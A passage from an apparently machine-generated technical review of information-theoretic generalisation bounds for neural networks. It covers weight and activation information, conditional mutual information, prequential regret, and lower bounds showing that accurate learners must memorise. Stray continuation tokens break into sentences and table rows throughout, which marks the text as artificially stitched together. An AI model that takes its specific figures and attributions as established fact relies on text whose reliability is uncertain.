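At the output, 34,700 nats gives a bound of √(34,700/(2 × 50,000)), or 0.59, which is correctly above the true gap of 0.50. At the input, the simplified formula gives about 0.02, which is far too low. The theorem still holds, because the simplified formula omits factors that become constant only when N is large enough. Here N is a tiny fraction of the billion possible inputs, so the omitted factors must be large. A small sum of the two information terms therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap at a realistic sample size.

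Kawaguchi and colleagues argue that activations still matter. The encoder's information about D can only grow as we include more layers, while I(x;z|y) can only fall. The sum of the two may therefore be smallest at a middle layer, where it can be less than the information in all the weights. Suppose the whole network holds 5,000 nats about D, but its first few layers hold only 1,000 and their activations keep 50 nats about x beyond what y provides. The sum at that layer is 1,050 nats. The later layers may hold a lot of information about D, but they receive only z, so they have few distinct cases in which to memorise labels.

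This is a good reason to measure both quantities, although the memorising network shows that the layer with the smallest sum need not have the smallest bound. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe compressing activations as one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

They also deal with the problem that I(x;z) can be infinite in a deterministic network. We can sort the activations into bins and use the information that remains, but if the binning changes the loss on any example by at most C, we have to add a penalty of 2C to the bound. Wider bins lower the measured information but usually raise C, so we can't make a network look compressed just by widening the bins. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's information plane had no such penalty for the choice of bins. Noise in the weights involves a similar trade-off.

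### A description length for the encoder

The encoder's information about the training set is hard to estimate, because it depends on what training would produce with other data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, bound a closely related quantity by the description length of the weights. Let X stand for all the training inputs together and Z for all their activations. They show that

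I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|φ) + I(X;φ) − I(X;φ|Z).

The first term on the right is the information that the activations hold about the inputs when we know the encoder. The second is the encoder's information about the training inputs. The third corrects for overlap, and since it is never negative, leaving it out gives an upper bound on I(X;Z). The proof splits I(X;Z,φ), the information that Z and φ together hold about X, in two ways.

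To detect memorisation, we have to keep the encoder term separate. In the coin-toss example, the activations on the training inputs are the stored labels. Those labels are independent of the inputs, so I(X;Z) is zero, as it would be for an encoder that ignored its input. But the encoder contains a lot of information about which inputs were in the training set, because it outputs a 1 for about 25,000 of them and for no other input. The overlap term cancels this information in the total.

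Yang and colleagues then bound the encoder term in three steps:

I(X;φ) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(w) ≤ average length of a code for the weights.

They assume that the weights have finite precision, as they do on any computer. An encoder can't hold more information than its entropy. Because the encoder is a function of the weights, its entropy can't exceed theirs, which in turn can't exceed the average length of a code that describes the weights. So if we can describe the weights briefly, the encoder can't have memorised much. The same argument limits the encoder term in Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound, which includes the labels as well as the inputs.

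The bound is very loose unless we compress the weights. At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network takes about 37 million nats to store, or more than 700 nats per training image. The entropy of the weights, H(w), also includes randomness unrelated to the data. An untrained network with random weights has a very large H(w) but no information about D. The chain of inequalities includes this randomness, which Hinton and van Camp's bits-back argument would subtract.

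Yang and colleagues conclude that a network whose weights have a short description is also compressed in the sense of the modern information bottleneck. Their inequality supports only part of this conclusion, because it doesn't limit I(X;Z|φ), the information that passes through a known encoder. The copying layer, for example, has a very short description but passes on all the information in its input. We would have to add noise or make the layer narrower to limit the information in its activations as well.

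## Which quantity tracks the generalisation gap in experiments

Achille and Soatto could test one prediction of their theory without knowing the total information in a network's weights. A network trained on random labels with their penalty should memorise all the labels when the multiplier β is below 1, and none when β is above 1.

### The price of a memorised label

Random labels contain no structure to learn, so a network can lower its training loss only by storing them. Suppose there are ten classes and the weights hold r nats about each label. The training loss is then at least 2.30 − r nats per example and the penalty is at least βr, so the whole objective is at least

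2.30 − (1 − β)r

nats per example. At β = 0.9, storing the whole label (r = 2.30) lowers this from 2.30 to 2.07. At β = 1.1, it raises it to 2.53. The formula is a straight line in r, so the best choice is always to store everything or nothing. The number of examples doesn't affect the threshold, because it multiplies the loss and the penalty equally.

Achille and Soatto tested this with a small version of AlexNet on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. To make their penalty the main restraint on memorising, they used no weight decay or data augmentation, and kept SGD noise low with large batches of 500 images. As β increased, the network switched sharply from fitting the labels to no longer fitting them near β = 1, for training sets of various sizes. They also compared three architectures on 10,000 images, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100. The small AlexNet, an all-convolutional network and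 a residual network all switched at similar values of β, somewhat below 1.

We should expect an early switch, because Achille and Soatto could not compute I(w;D) and instead penalised a KL divergence that bounds it from above. If the code for the weights uses c nats for every nat of label information, memorising stops reducing the penalised loss at β = 1/c.

Achille and Soatto also measured the information in the weights directly, with β fixed at 0.1 and 30,000 training images. It rose as they randomised a larger share of the labels. Fully random labels added about 3 nats per image, compared with 2.30 in theory. The measure includes an arbitrary constant, so one network's total means nothing by itself. But the networks trained on true and random labels have the same architecture and therefore the same constant, so it cancels when we subtract one total from the other, and it doesn't affect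 the threshold either.

The two results are consistent, since a code that uses 3 nats to store a label that carries 2.30 would move the threshold to about 0.77. The closeness of 3 to 2.30 may still be partly coincidence. At β = 0.1, an extra nat is worth storing even if it lowers the loss by only 0.1 nats, so the network was under little pressure to store less.

This is the best quantitative evidence for the theory, since few other accounts of overfitting predict the point at which a regulariser will stop a network from memorising. But the evidence comes from data with nothing to learn.

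### Changing the information while keeping the data

With true labels, Achille and Soatto found a wide range of β above 1 in which the network fitted the data without much overfitting. Test accuracy was highest near β = 1 and rose with the number of examples. The information needed to fit the true labels levelled off as the training set grew, which is expected if the network is learning a source of limited complexity.

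They then trained the all-convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in two sets of runs. In the first, they used ordinary training with weight decay and added weights by increasing the number of filters. Test error fell and then levelled off. In the second, they kept the network's size fixed and varied β. Test error followed a U-shaped curve, with overfitting at low β and underfitting at high β. Textbooks describe this curve for models of increasing complexity, but it did not appear when they increased the number of weights.

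The sweep over β changes the information while keeping the images, labels and architecture fixed, so it is closer to a test of cause than a comparison of true and random labels. But test error follows a U-shaped curve for almost any regulariser as its strength goes from far too weak to far too strong. The right-hand side of the curve is also not evidence about the generalisation gap, because a network that underfits has a high test error due to its high training error, and its gap may be close to zero.

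In 2020, Harutyunyan and colleagues made a more selective change by restricting only the label information in the weights. This prevented memorisation on MNIST digits with mostly wrong labels, which supports a causal role for label information when the labels are noisy. The experiment doesn't completely isolate that role, because their method updates the classifier with predicted gradients, which differ in direction from the real ones and may better train it to recognise the true digit. The result is also weak evidence about networks trained on clean labels, which contain few mistakes to memorise.

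### An estimate that follows the gap

Most networks are trained without a penalty on information, so studying them requires an estimate that works after or during ordinary training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, proposed one that takes little extra computation:

estimate = (N/T) Σ (Δ·g_t)²

Here Δ is the change in the weights from a pretrained starting point, g_t is the gradient of the loss on batch t, and the sum runs over T batches. A direction in weight space contributes only if the weights have moved along it and the loss is sensitive to it. The average squared gradient approximates the Fisher information matrix, so the estimate combines curvature with distance, much as Achille and colleagues suggested in their reply to Dinh and colleagues.

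Wang and colleagues computed it for small fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared it with the difference between training and test accuracy.

- **Label noise:** As they corrupted more of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy changed little and test accuracy fell sharply. The estimate rose with the gap.
- **Width:** On MNIST, 32 hidden units were nearly enough to fit the training set, but wider networks did better on new images. The estimate fell along with the gap, while the overall size of the weights grew.
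- **Depth:** With one to four layers, the estimate rose early in training and then fell. Both changes happened faster in deeper networks. In the four-layer network it rose again at the end, which they interpreted as overfitting.
- **Batch size:** With the same learning rate and number of updates, batches of 16 gave the smallest gap, the best test accuracy and the lowest estimate.

The rise and fall in the estimated information in the weights also occurred with linear, tanh, ReLU and sigmoid units, unlike the compression of activations that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured. But gradients shrink as a network fits its training labels, which lowers the estimate even if the weights lose no information.

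The derivation has a deeper problem. Wang and colleagues assume Gaussian distributions for the weights and drop the terms that their assumptions make constant. This leaves the average squared distance of the trained weights from their mean, measured relative to how much the weights vary between training sets. For any network and dataset, that average equals the number of weights, just as a single variable's squared distance from its mean, divided by its variance, always averages 1. The estimate differs between networks only because of later approximations, mainly the use of one network's Fisher matrix in place of the true variation. We should therefore treat it as an empirical gauge, because its value has no meaning in nats.

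In one of their experiments, the estimate of information fell with the generalisation gap, although the information itself must have increased. They trained a network on growing numbers of randomly labelled images. Test accuracy stayed at 10% and training accuracy fell slightly, so the gap shrank. This matches the caption but contradicts the paper's text, which describes the gap as larger. The estimate fell too, but the network still fitted nearly all the labels, and storing more random labels takes more information in total.

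Wang and colleagues also used the estimate to train networks. They penalised the distance from the starting point, weighted by the Fisher matrix, and added noise to each update so that training would sample from a distribution of weights. The table gives test accuracy for a VGG image network.

| Dataset | Ordinary SGD | With weight penalty | With dropout | With information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
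| CIFAR-10 | 77.03% | 77.13% | 78.95% | 80.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.07% | 50.84% | 52.34% | 56.47% |
| STL-10 | 54.31% | 55.30% | 56.35% | 58.83% |
| SVHN | 93.57% | 93.60% | 93.61% | 93.88% |

The improvements are larger than the reported uncertainty on the first three datasets but not on SVHN. The information-penalised network also had the lowest estimate of the four. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the method also adds noise and the comparison includes no run with the noise alone.

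### Correlations across 540 networks

Kawaguchi and colleagues compared information in the weights with information in the activations by training 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the depth, weight decay, batch size and random seed, and drew five different training sets of 15,000 images. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if plotting the gap against the measure gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

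They also ran smaller experiments. In one, they trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, using 50 training points, and held the information in the activations at about half its usual value. If activation information is the same in every network, something else must explain differences in the generalisation gap, and information in the weights is the obvious candidate. They discarded 36 networks that fitted the training points poorly. The remaining experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and did not constrain activation information.

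The table shows the correlations with the gap in loss.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Points in a plane, activation information held fixed | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in all the weights | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Information in the activations | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Best combination of the two | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

For CIFAR-10, the activation figure uses the layer with the least information. The best combination adds the information in a layer's activations, given the label, to the information in the weights up to that layer, and takes the layer with the smallest sum. This sum appears in their theorem on learned encoders. A slightly different estimate of the weight information gave 0.84.

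At first sight, these results favour Tishby's view over Achille and Soatto's. Information in the activations predicts the gap better everywhere except on MNIST, and in the experiment designed to reveal the role of the weights, their information predicts almost nothing. (The activation estimate could still vary there, because Kawaguchi and colleagues fixed one estimate on the 50 training points and then calculated another on 500 new ones.)

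The weight estimate is too inaccurate to support that conclusion. Kawaguchi and colleagues calculated it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the weights for each training set, using a method called SWAG. They then drew weights from one Gaussian and compared the weights' log probability under that Gaussian with their average log probability under all the Gaussians. If only five training sets are possible, the weights can contain at most log 5, or 1.61 nats, of information about which one was used. The estimate for the CIFAR-10 network with the lowest test loss was 5.8 million nats.

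The excess comes from averaging logarithms, a choice made for numerical stability. Suppose the Gaussians for two training sets lie 10 standard deviations apart. The weights then identify the training set with near certainty, so the information is log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the estimate is 25 nats. Moving the Gaussians to 100 standard deviations apart leaves the information at 0.69 nats but raises the estimate to 2,500. The estimate is a valid upper bound, but in practice it measures how far apart the solutions are. The activation estimate has the same fault. A sample of 15,000 images limits the information in the activations to 9.6 nats, but the estimates for the same network ranged from about 5,700 to 59,000.

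Both columns of estimates for that network help to explain why the combination does well.

| Layer | Activations, given the label | Weights up to this layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 57,783 | 0 | 57,783 |
| After the first convolution | 17,790 | 3,714 | 21,504 |
| After the first residual block | 15,429 | 948,900 | 964,330 |
| After the second residual block | 7,695 | 2,124,700 | 2,132,400 |
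| After the third residual block | 5,330 | 5,824,400 | 5,829,700 |

The sum of weight and activation information is smallest at the first convolution, where 83% of it comes from the activations. The best predictor therefore leaves out nearly all the weights, including those in every residual block. Activation information alone is always smallest at the last layer, so the sum may predict better partly because it is taken at a different layer. In the five-class experiment, the weight estimates were so large that adding them to the activation estimates gave a correlation of only 0.02. Kawaguchi and colleagues had to rescale the weight estimates to reach 0.41.

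The combination's advantage on CIFAR-10 also depends on how the activations are measured. When Kawaguchi and colleagues based the noise they added for the analysis on the largest activation in each layer, activation information alone had a correlation of 0.85, slightly above every combination. The combinations still ranked the networks somewhat better.

The training loss, a much simpler quantity, tracks the gap just as well. Across the same 540 networks, the correlation with the gap in loss is −0.84 for the training loss and −0.85 for the training error. Some networks fitted only 54% of their training labels, and others fitted all of them. The closer a network came to a perfect fit, the larger its gap tended to be, partly because the gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Any measure that reflects how thoroughly a network fitted its training set would therefore correlate with the gap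 in this collection, whether or not it measured information.

We can learn more about cause by training networks to reduce the measure itself. In another experiment on the five-class problem, Kawaguchi and colleagues measured activation information by sorting activations into bins. Its correlation with the gap was 0.30 after ordinary training and −0.04 after training with a penalty on activation information. The weight estimate's correlation with the gap also fell, from 0.19 to 0.06. A correlation that disappears when we change how networks are trained is unlikely to reflect a direct cause, although estimates this crude might miss a real causal effect.

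These weak correlations do not contradict the theorems. A counterexample would need a large average gap and an accurately measured low I(w;D). Testing the stronger claim that information governs the gap requires an estimator whose errors are smaller than the differences in information between networks.

### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues avoid estimating probability distributions over millions of weights. They use a code for the training labels, in which the sender and receiver share the images and the training procedure, and no weights are sent at all:

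1. The sender transmits the first block of labels using equal probabilities for every class.
2. Both sides train the same network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this network's predictions to encode the next block, and they repeat the process until the receiver has every label.

The receiver can then train the final network, so the message has conveyed both the labels and the weights. Statisticians call this a *prequential* code. The *prequential regret* is the length of the message minus the final network's total loss on the training examples. That loss is the length needed to send the labels if both sides already had the final network, so the regret is roughly the length needed to convey what the network learned.

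Suppose there are ten classes and 10,000 training examples in four blocks. Blocks of 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 6,000 labels take 2.30, 1.50, 1.00 and 0.60 nats per label to encode, so the whole message is 9,400 nats long. Subtracting a final training loss of 0.01 nats per example leaves a regret of 9,300 nats, or 0.93 per example. With random labels, earlier blocks don't help predict later ones, so every label takes at least 2.30 nats to encode. A network that memorises them all has a regret of at least 2.30 nats per example, which matches the minimum information in its weights.

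For true labels the connection with information is looser. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the information that the weights contain about the labels, given the inputs. They assume that the network gives its training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign by inferring them from the weights. They can't check this assumption directly, and note that it can fail in networks that underfit or strongly memorise. The result also leaves out the information that the weights contain about the inputs themselves, which is part of I(w;D).

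Their theorem linking regret to test error gives no usable guarantee, so the case for regret rests on the experiments. The theorem's code has to specify which examples from a pool of training and test data were used for training. The probability that a random split puts every test example among the mistakes is at least as high as the probability of any one particular split. The code length needed to specify the split is therefore enough by itself to make the bound vacuous, and the bound allows a test error of 100% even if the regret is zero.

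Yang and colleagues trained 540 CIFAR-10 networks with the same range of depths, weight decays, batch sizes and training sets that Kawaguchi and colleagues used. The correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. They also trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100 and report a similarly strong relation. Three of those networks had negative regret, which can't be an upper bound on information. All three fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

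The comparison with the earlier study is inexact. Yang and colleagues took the other measures' correlations from the earlier paper, but calculated their own using new networks trained with a higher initial learning rate. They also excluded networks with training accuracy of 85% or less, some of which contributed to the earlier figures.

A more important reservation is that regret already contains something close to the gap. The network encodes each label after the first block before training on it, so the message length for those labels is a sum of losses on unseen examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the final block held about 12% of the images, and the network that encoded it had trained on the other 88%. Its loss on that block estimates test loss, so subtracting the final training loss nearly matches the definition of the generalisation gap.

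We can separate this part exactly by using *excess description length*, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues introduced in *Excess description length of learning generalizable predictors* (January 2026). As Yang and colleagues describe it, this is the prequential message length minus the final network's loss on test data instead of training data. If we scale the test loss to the same number of examples, then

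regret per example = generalisation gap + excess description length per example.

The table applies this to the two cases above, with a final test loss of 0.50 for the true labels. For the random labels, the assumption is that every network spreads its probability evenly over the classes for each new image.

| | Regret | Generalisation gap | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
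| Random labels | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

The excess description length measures how much the network's predictions for new examples improved during training, so memorised labels don't add to it. It is usually positive, since earlier networks tend to predict new examples less well than the final one. Regret and the gap would therefore correlate to some extent even if information in the weights were unrelated to generalisation. A correlation of 0.92 still implies that the other part of the sum varied little across these networks, or varied along with the gap. To find out whether regret adds anything, one would have to compare it with the simplest alternative, the loss on a held-out 12% of the training images.

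### Language models

Experimenters can measure memory better in language models by training them on random strings whose information content they know exactly. In 2025, Morris and colleagues found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight by measuring how well the models reproduce those strings, so the result doesn't depend on fitting a Gaussian to the weights or choosing a noise level.

We can use that limit to estimate the largest gap that memorisation could cause. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, so its capacity would be about 446 million bits, or 0.05 bits for each of the 9 billion tokens in OpenWebText. If the tokens were independent and the capacity were a strict limit on I(w;D), Xu and Raginsky's bound would keep the average gap in next-token error below about 13 percentage points. Neither condition quite holds, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other and tests with random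 strings may underestimate how much the weights can store. But the calculation suggests why models trained on far more text than they can store need not overfit much, even without a penalty on information.

Morris and colleagues observed that their models shifted from memorising to learning general patterns once the data exceeded the models' capacity. This doesn't show that reduced memorisation improved generalisation, because the experiment varied the amount of data, and more data would improve a model's predictions anyway.

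Regret is easy to calculate for a language model trained on each piece of text only once. The model predicts every batch before training on it, so the running total of its losses is a prequential code length. But regret should no longer track the generalisation gap here. Suppose the running loss averages 3.3 nats per token and the final model has a loss of 3.0 on both old and new text. The regret is 0.3 nats per token, all of it excess description length, and the gap is zero. A model that learned more slowly but reached the same final loss would have a higher regret and still have no gap.

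## Whether a network must hold little information to generalise

Achille and Soatto's account would be much stronger if a network had to hold little information about its training set to do well on new data. The earlier example of a network that stores an unused copy of the training labels shows that this isn't strictly necessary. Deleting that copy wouldn't change the network's predictions, but theorists have found other learning problems where no learner can do well while holding little information.

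### Thresholds

The earliest of these results concerns learning a threshold, one of the simplest tasks in learning theory. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to M, and the label is 1 for every number at or above an unknown threshold and 0 for the rest. In *Learners that Use Little Information*, Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) considered learners that output a threshold and make no errors on their N training examples. They proved that, for some distribution of inputs, the output must reveal at least (log log M)/N² bits about the training set, up to a constant factor. This bound grows without limit as M grows, although the number of examples needed to learn a threshold doesn't depend on M.

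The requirement is tiny for realistic numbers. With 64-bit inputs, log log M is 6, so ten examples give 0.06 bits if we ignore the constant. The theorem also left open whether a learner could avoid the requirement by making a few training errors or by outputting some other kind of function. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, cites later work with Shay Moran showing that even learners that can output other functions must reveal an unbounded amount of information.

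A learner that knows how the inputs are distributed can avoid the problem. With 1,000 examples, it can fix 1,000 candidate thresholds in advance, spaced so that equal shares of the inputs fall between neighbours, and output the one with the fewest training errors. Its choice among the 1,000 candidates holds at most 6.9 nats of information. Bassily and colleagues prove a similar result for every class of functions with a finite VC dimension.

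### Conditional mutual information

Suppose a threshold learner takes real numbers as inputs and outputs the smallest training input labelled 1. It stores only one example, but I(w;D) is infinite because that example has infinitely many digits. In 2020 Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced conditional mutual information (CMI), which depends on how well an observer can recognise the training examples.

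1. Draw N pairs of examples.
2. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The other becomes a test example.
3. Train the network, then show an observer the weights and all 2N examples. The CMI is the information that the weights reveal about the coin tosses.

Each toss contains 0.69 nats of information, so the CMI is at most 0.69N. For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that the average generalisation gap is at most √(2 × CMI/N). With 1,000 examples, the threshold learner outputs one of 2,000 numbers that the observer can see. Its CMI is therefore at most log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, and the bound limits the average gap to 12 percentage points.

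Even a finite CMI can be too large to give a useful bound. In the earlier example of the mean of 50,000 numbers, every possible outcome of the coin tosses gives a different mean, so an observer with unlimited time could work out all the tosses from its exact value. The CMI is therefore at its maximum of about 34,700 nats, which gives a bound of 1.18, although the true gap is almost zero. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, note that many deterministic algorithms have this problem. One remedy is to show the observer only one pair at a time, which helps here because each number barely affects the mean.

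### Gradient descent on convex problems

A loss is convex if its graph never curves downwards as the weights vary, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Theorists use convex problems to model networks with more weights than examples, because both can have many solutions that fit the training data, only some of which do well on new data. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and the loss never changes faster than the weights do, gradient descent with suitable settings and N training examples gets within a constant times 1/√N of the lowest possible test loss, however many weights there are.

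Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) that bounds based on I(w;D) or CMI cannot explain this rate. In one of the problems they use, each training example is one of 2N² directions, chosen at random, and each direction has its own weight. The loss on an example is minus the weight for its direction.

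With N = 100, there are 20,000 weights. Gradient descent starts from zero and ends with a weight of about 0.1 on each direction in the training set and zero on all the others. The training loss is about −0.1. The test loss is almost zero, because a new example nearly always has a direction that wasn't in the training set. The gap between the two losses is therefore about 0.1, or 1/√N.

The weights effectively list the training examples, so the CMI is close to its maximum of 69 nats. For convex problems of this kind, the bound becomes √(8 × CMI/N), which is about 2.3. This is vacuous because the losses lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 2. With 10,000 examples, the gap falls to 0.01, but the bound stays at about 2.3.

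CMI measures how many examples an observer can recognise, regardless of how much each affects the loss. Because the weight vector has length at most 1, a learner that memorises N directions equally can give each a weight of at most 1/√N. Here the limit on length keeps the gap small, even though the learner has memorised all of them.

Haghifam and colleagues then tried to hide the training examples by adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every weight, with a penalty for the resulting change in loss. In another example, no amount of noise gives a useful bound. Weak noise leaves the training examples recognisable, while strong noise changes the loss by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows. PAC-Bayes bounds that use the same kind of noise fail too. But this example needs about 630 million weights for only 20 training examples, and the number of weights more than doubles with each further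 example. The theorem also doesn't cover noise that is stronger in flat directions, the kind Achille and colleagues use.

### Every accurate learner

Livni proved a lower bound on I(w;D) for any algorithm that gets within ε of the lowest test loss, not only gradient descent. The proof uses a very easy problem. Each example is a point in d dimensions with coordinates of ±1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance from the weights to that point, so the best weights are the mean of the source. For each such algorithm, there is a source for which I(w;D) is at least a constant times d/(ε⁵N⁶), ignoring logarithms.

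The proof uses a fingerprinting lemma, a tool from privacy research. A learner that doesn't know the mean has to estimate it from the sample, so an accurate estimate must partly follow the sample's random variation. The estimate therefore contains a little information about D in each of many coordinates, and the total grows in proportion to d. The explicit constant is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so with N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the proof guarantees one nat of information only if there are more than 10³⁶ weights.

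We can get more realistic figures by adding noise to the average of the training points, as in the earlier example. The table uses 50,000 training points and divides the loss by 4 to keep it between 0 and 1. The true generalisation gap is 0.00001 in every row.

| Number of weights | Test loss added by the noise | I(w;D) | Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 million | 0.000005 | 572,000 nats | 2.4 |
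| 1.65 million | 0.005 | 825 nats | 0.09 |
| 27 billion | 0.005 | 13.5 million nats | 12 |

Giving up a little accuracy yields an informative bound for a network with 1.65 million weights, but the same loss leaves the bound far above 1 for a network with 27 billion. Low information is incompatible with good accuracy only when the number of weights is large compared with N².

CMI has the same difficulty, even though it cannot exceed 0.69N however many weights there are. Livni asked whether any algorithm could learn at the best possible rate with a CMI well below √N, and Attias and colleagues proved that none can. If the number of weights is at least of order N² log N, then for every learner that gets within ε of the lowest test loss, there is a source for which its CMI is at least of order 1/ε². An efficient learner needs only about 1/ε² examples, so its CMI is proportional to N and its bound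 doesn't shrink as N grows. The same holds when the observer sees only one pair at a time.

A learner with more data than it needs can limit its CMI by training on only a random subset. Up to constants, 100 examples are enough to get within 0.1 of the lowest loss. A learner that uses only 100 examples has a CMI of about 100 however large the full training set is, so the CMI bound falls to 0.1 only when that set has 10,000 examples. The bound can therefore certify good performance, but only with far more data than the learner needs.

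High CMI need not mean that anyone can identify particular training examples, because the information could be spread thinly over all of them. Attias and colleagues therefore designed an attacker that sees the weights and one example, knows the source, and must decide whether the example was used in training. The attacker almost never mistakes a fresh example for a training example, yet it recognises a fixed fraction of an efficient learner's training set. It checks how closely the weights align with the example. In many dimensions a fresh example is almost perpendicular to the weights, so even a slight alignment is enough to identify a training example.

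### When storing examples improves accuracy

In 2020 Vitaly Feldman gave a reason to expect models trained on ordinary data to memorise some of it. Many natural datasets contain a long tail of rare cases, and a model may be able to predict a rare case correctly only by memorising the one similar example in its training set.

Suppose 80% of images belong to common types that a network classifies perfectly. The other 20% belong to 10,000 equally frequent rare types. Each rare type has one of ten labels, which the network can learn only from images of that type. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 37% of the rare types don't appear and another 37% appear exactly once. The table compares a network that stores the label of every rare type it has seen with one that stores only the labels of those it has seen at least twice.

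| | Stores every label seen | Stores labels seen at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| Information about types seen once | 8,500 nats | 0 nats |
| Training error | 0% | 6.6% |
| Test error | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Generalisation gap | 6.6 points | 6.6 points |

The extra 8,500 nats halve the test error and leave the gap unchanged. Achille and Soatto's penalty would remove them at any β above 1, because it makes a label that appears only once no more worth storing than a random one. A network that stores rare types will also store mislabelled images, because the two can look exactly alike during training.

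In 2021, Gavin Brown, Feldman and colleagues proved that in some problems an accurate learner's weights must reveal a large amount about the sample, even to someone who already knows the source. This information, which corresponds to the term I(w;D|θ) in Achille and Soatto's analysis, includes details that have no bearing on the task. Achille and Soatto could reply that the labels of rare types are information about the source, which their theory counts as useful, but this doesn't answer the 2021 result, because its measure already excludes information about the source.

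For instance, suppose the examples are long strings of binary digits, each rare type is defined by the digits at some of the positions, and the learner has seen one string of a given type. It can't tell which positions matter, so it has to keep nearly all the digits. A second string of that type would reveal many of the irrelevant positions, because the two strings would differ there. In 2025 Feldman, Guy Kornowski and Xin Lyu studied this trade-off using strong data processing inequalities, which quantify how much information a noisy step must lose. For several simple classification problems, they found that the amount a learner must memorise is proportional to the dimension of the data when it has only a few examples, and falls as it gets more.

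Language models face a similar problem with arbitrary facts such as phone numbers. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats the task as telling a set of known facts from a much larger set of plausible false statements. It measures memory as the mutual information between the weights and the set of facts. A model that accepts every fact and a share ε of the false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is about 6.6 bits when ε is 1% and 10 bits when it is 0.1%.

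Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited, the model with the lowest cross-entropy gives the same high confidence to all the facts and to some false statements. They found this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in language models fine-tuned on book numbers. They accept that regularisation discourages networks from memorising, as one would expect from Achille and Soatto's theory, but argue that this can make a model worse at recalling rare facts.

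### Information in predictions and losses

Some researchers responded to these difficulties by measuring the information about the coin tosses in a network's behaviour instead of in its weights. In 2021 Hrayr Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a version of CMI based on the network's predictions for the 2N examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou had already defined one based on its losses, called evaluated CMI. By the data processing inequality, neither can exceed the CMI of the weights. Neither measure changes if a network carries an unused copy of the labels or someone rescales its ReLU layers. Haghifam and colleagues report that the prediction-based bounds are practical to compute and can be non-vacuous.

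But these measures no longer concern the weights, so they can't support the claim that the length of the weights' description governs generalisation. The loss-based version can also come very close to restating the gap. Suppose a classifier makes no training errors and mislabels 9% of new images. In 9% of pairs, it mislabels one image, which must be the test image, so the coin toss can be worked out from the losses. In the other pairs, the losses give no information about the toss. The information per pair is 0.09 × 0.69, or 0.062 nats, which is the test error multiplied by a constant.

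Measuring only the information in the losses doesn't make the bound useful for gradient descent either. In the example with 20,000 directions, the loss is about −0.1 on training examples and almost always zero on the others, so the training set can be identified from the losses as clearly as from the weights.

### Analysing a compressed surrogate

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, kept CMI but applied it to a surrogate, a compressed version of the trained weights that they constructed in three steps.

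1. Use a random matrix to project the weights onto a space with far fewer dimensions.
2. Add noise to the result, so that it holds only limited information.
3. Use the same matrix to map it back to the original number of dimensions.

The original learner's generalisation gap is at most the surrogate's CMI bound plus the average difference between the two learners' gaps. For the inner-product problem that Attias and colleagues studied, projecting onto a single dimension is enough to limit the gap to 8/√N. With 50,000 examples this limit is 0.036, whereas the ordinary CMI bound can be vacuous. The same method works for Livni's problem, because the squared distance differs from an inner product only by terms that don't affect the gap.

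This shows that a suitable CMI argument can give the right rate in problems where the ordinary bound fails. It doesn't show that good learners hold little information, because the bound is the same for every algorithm, including one that memorises its whole training set. Livni had already pointed out that a standard argument limits the generalisation gap in this problem to a constant times 1/√N for all weight vectors of length at most 1, so the shape of the problem is enough to explain the small gap.

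Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that a learner doesn't need to memorise to generalise well. For any learner in the inner-product problem, they construct a surrogate that has nearly the same generalisation gap, and no attacker can reliably recover a substantial fraction of the training set from this surrogate. They acknowledge that this doesn't contradict Attias and colleagues, whose theorem assumes weights of bounded length. The squared length of the surrogate's weights grows at least as fast as N³ in the dimensions that the original published theorem requires.

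A similar gap is also a weaker guarantee than similar accuracy, since a learner that ignores its data has an average gap of zero. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove separately that a surrogate's test loss can be close to the original's, but the surrogate's construction can depend on the source of the data, which a real learner doesn't know. Their reply therefore doesn't remove the original learner's need to memorise. The earlier bounds for compressed language models and noisy copies have the same limitation.

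### From convex problems to trained networks

The lower bounds show that for every learner there is some source of data on which it must reveal a lot about its training set. A network trained on photographs faces one particular source, on which it may reveal much less. The theorems don't show that an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has to hold much information about its training set. Haghifam and colleagues also point to noisy versions of gradient descent that have non-vacuous information bounds for deep networks on standard image datasets.

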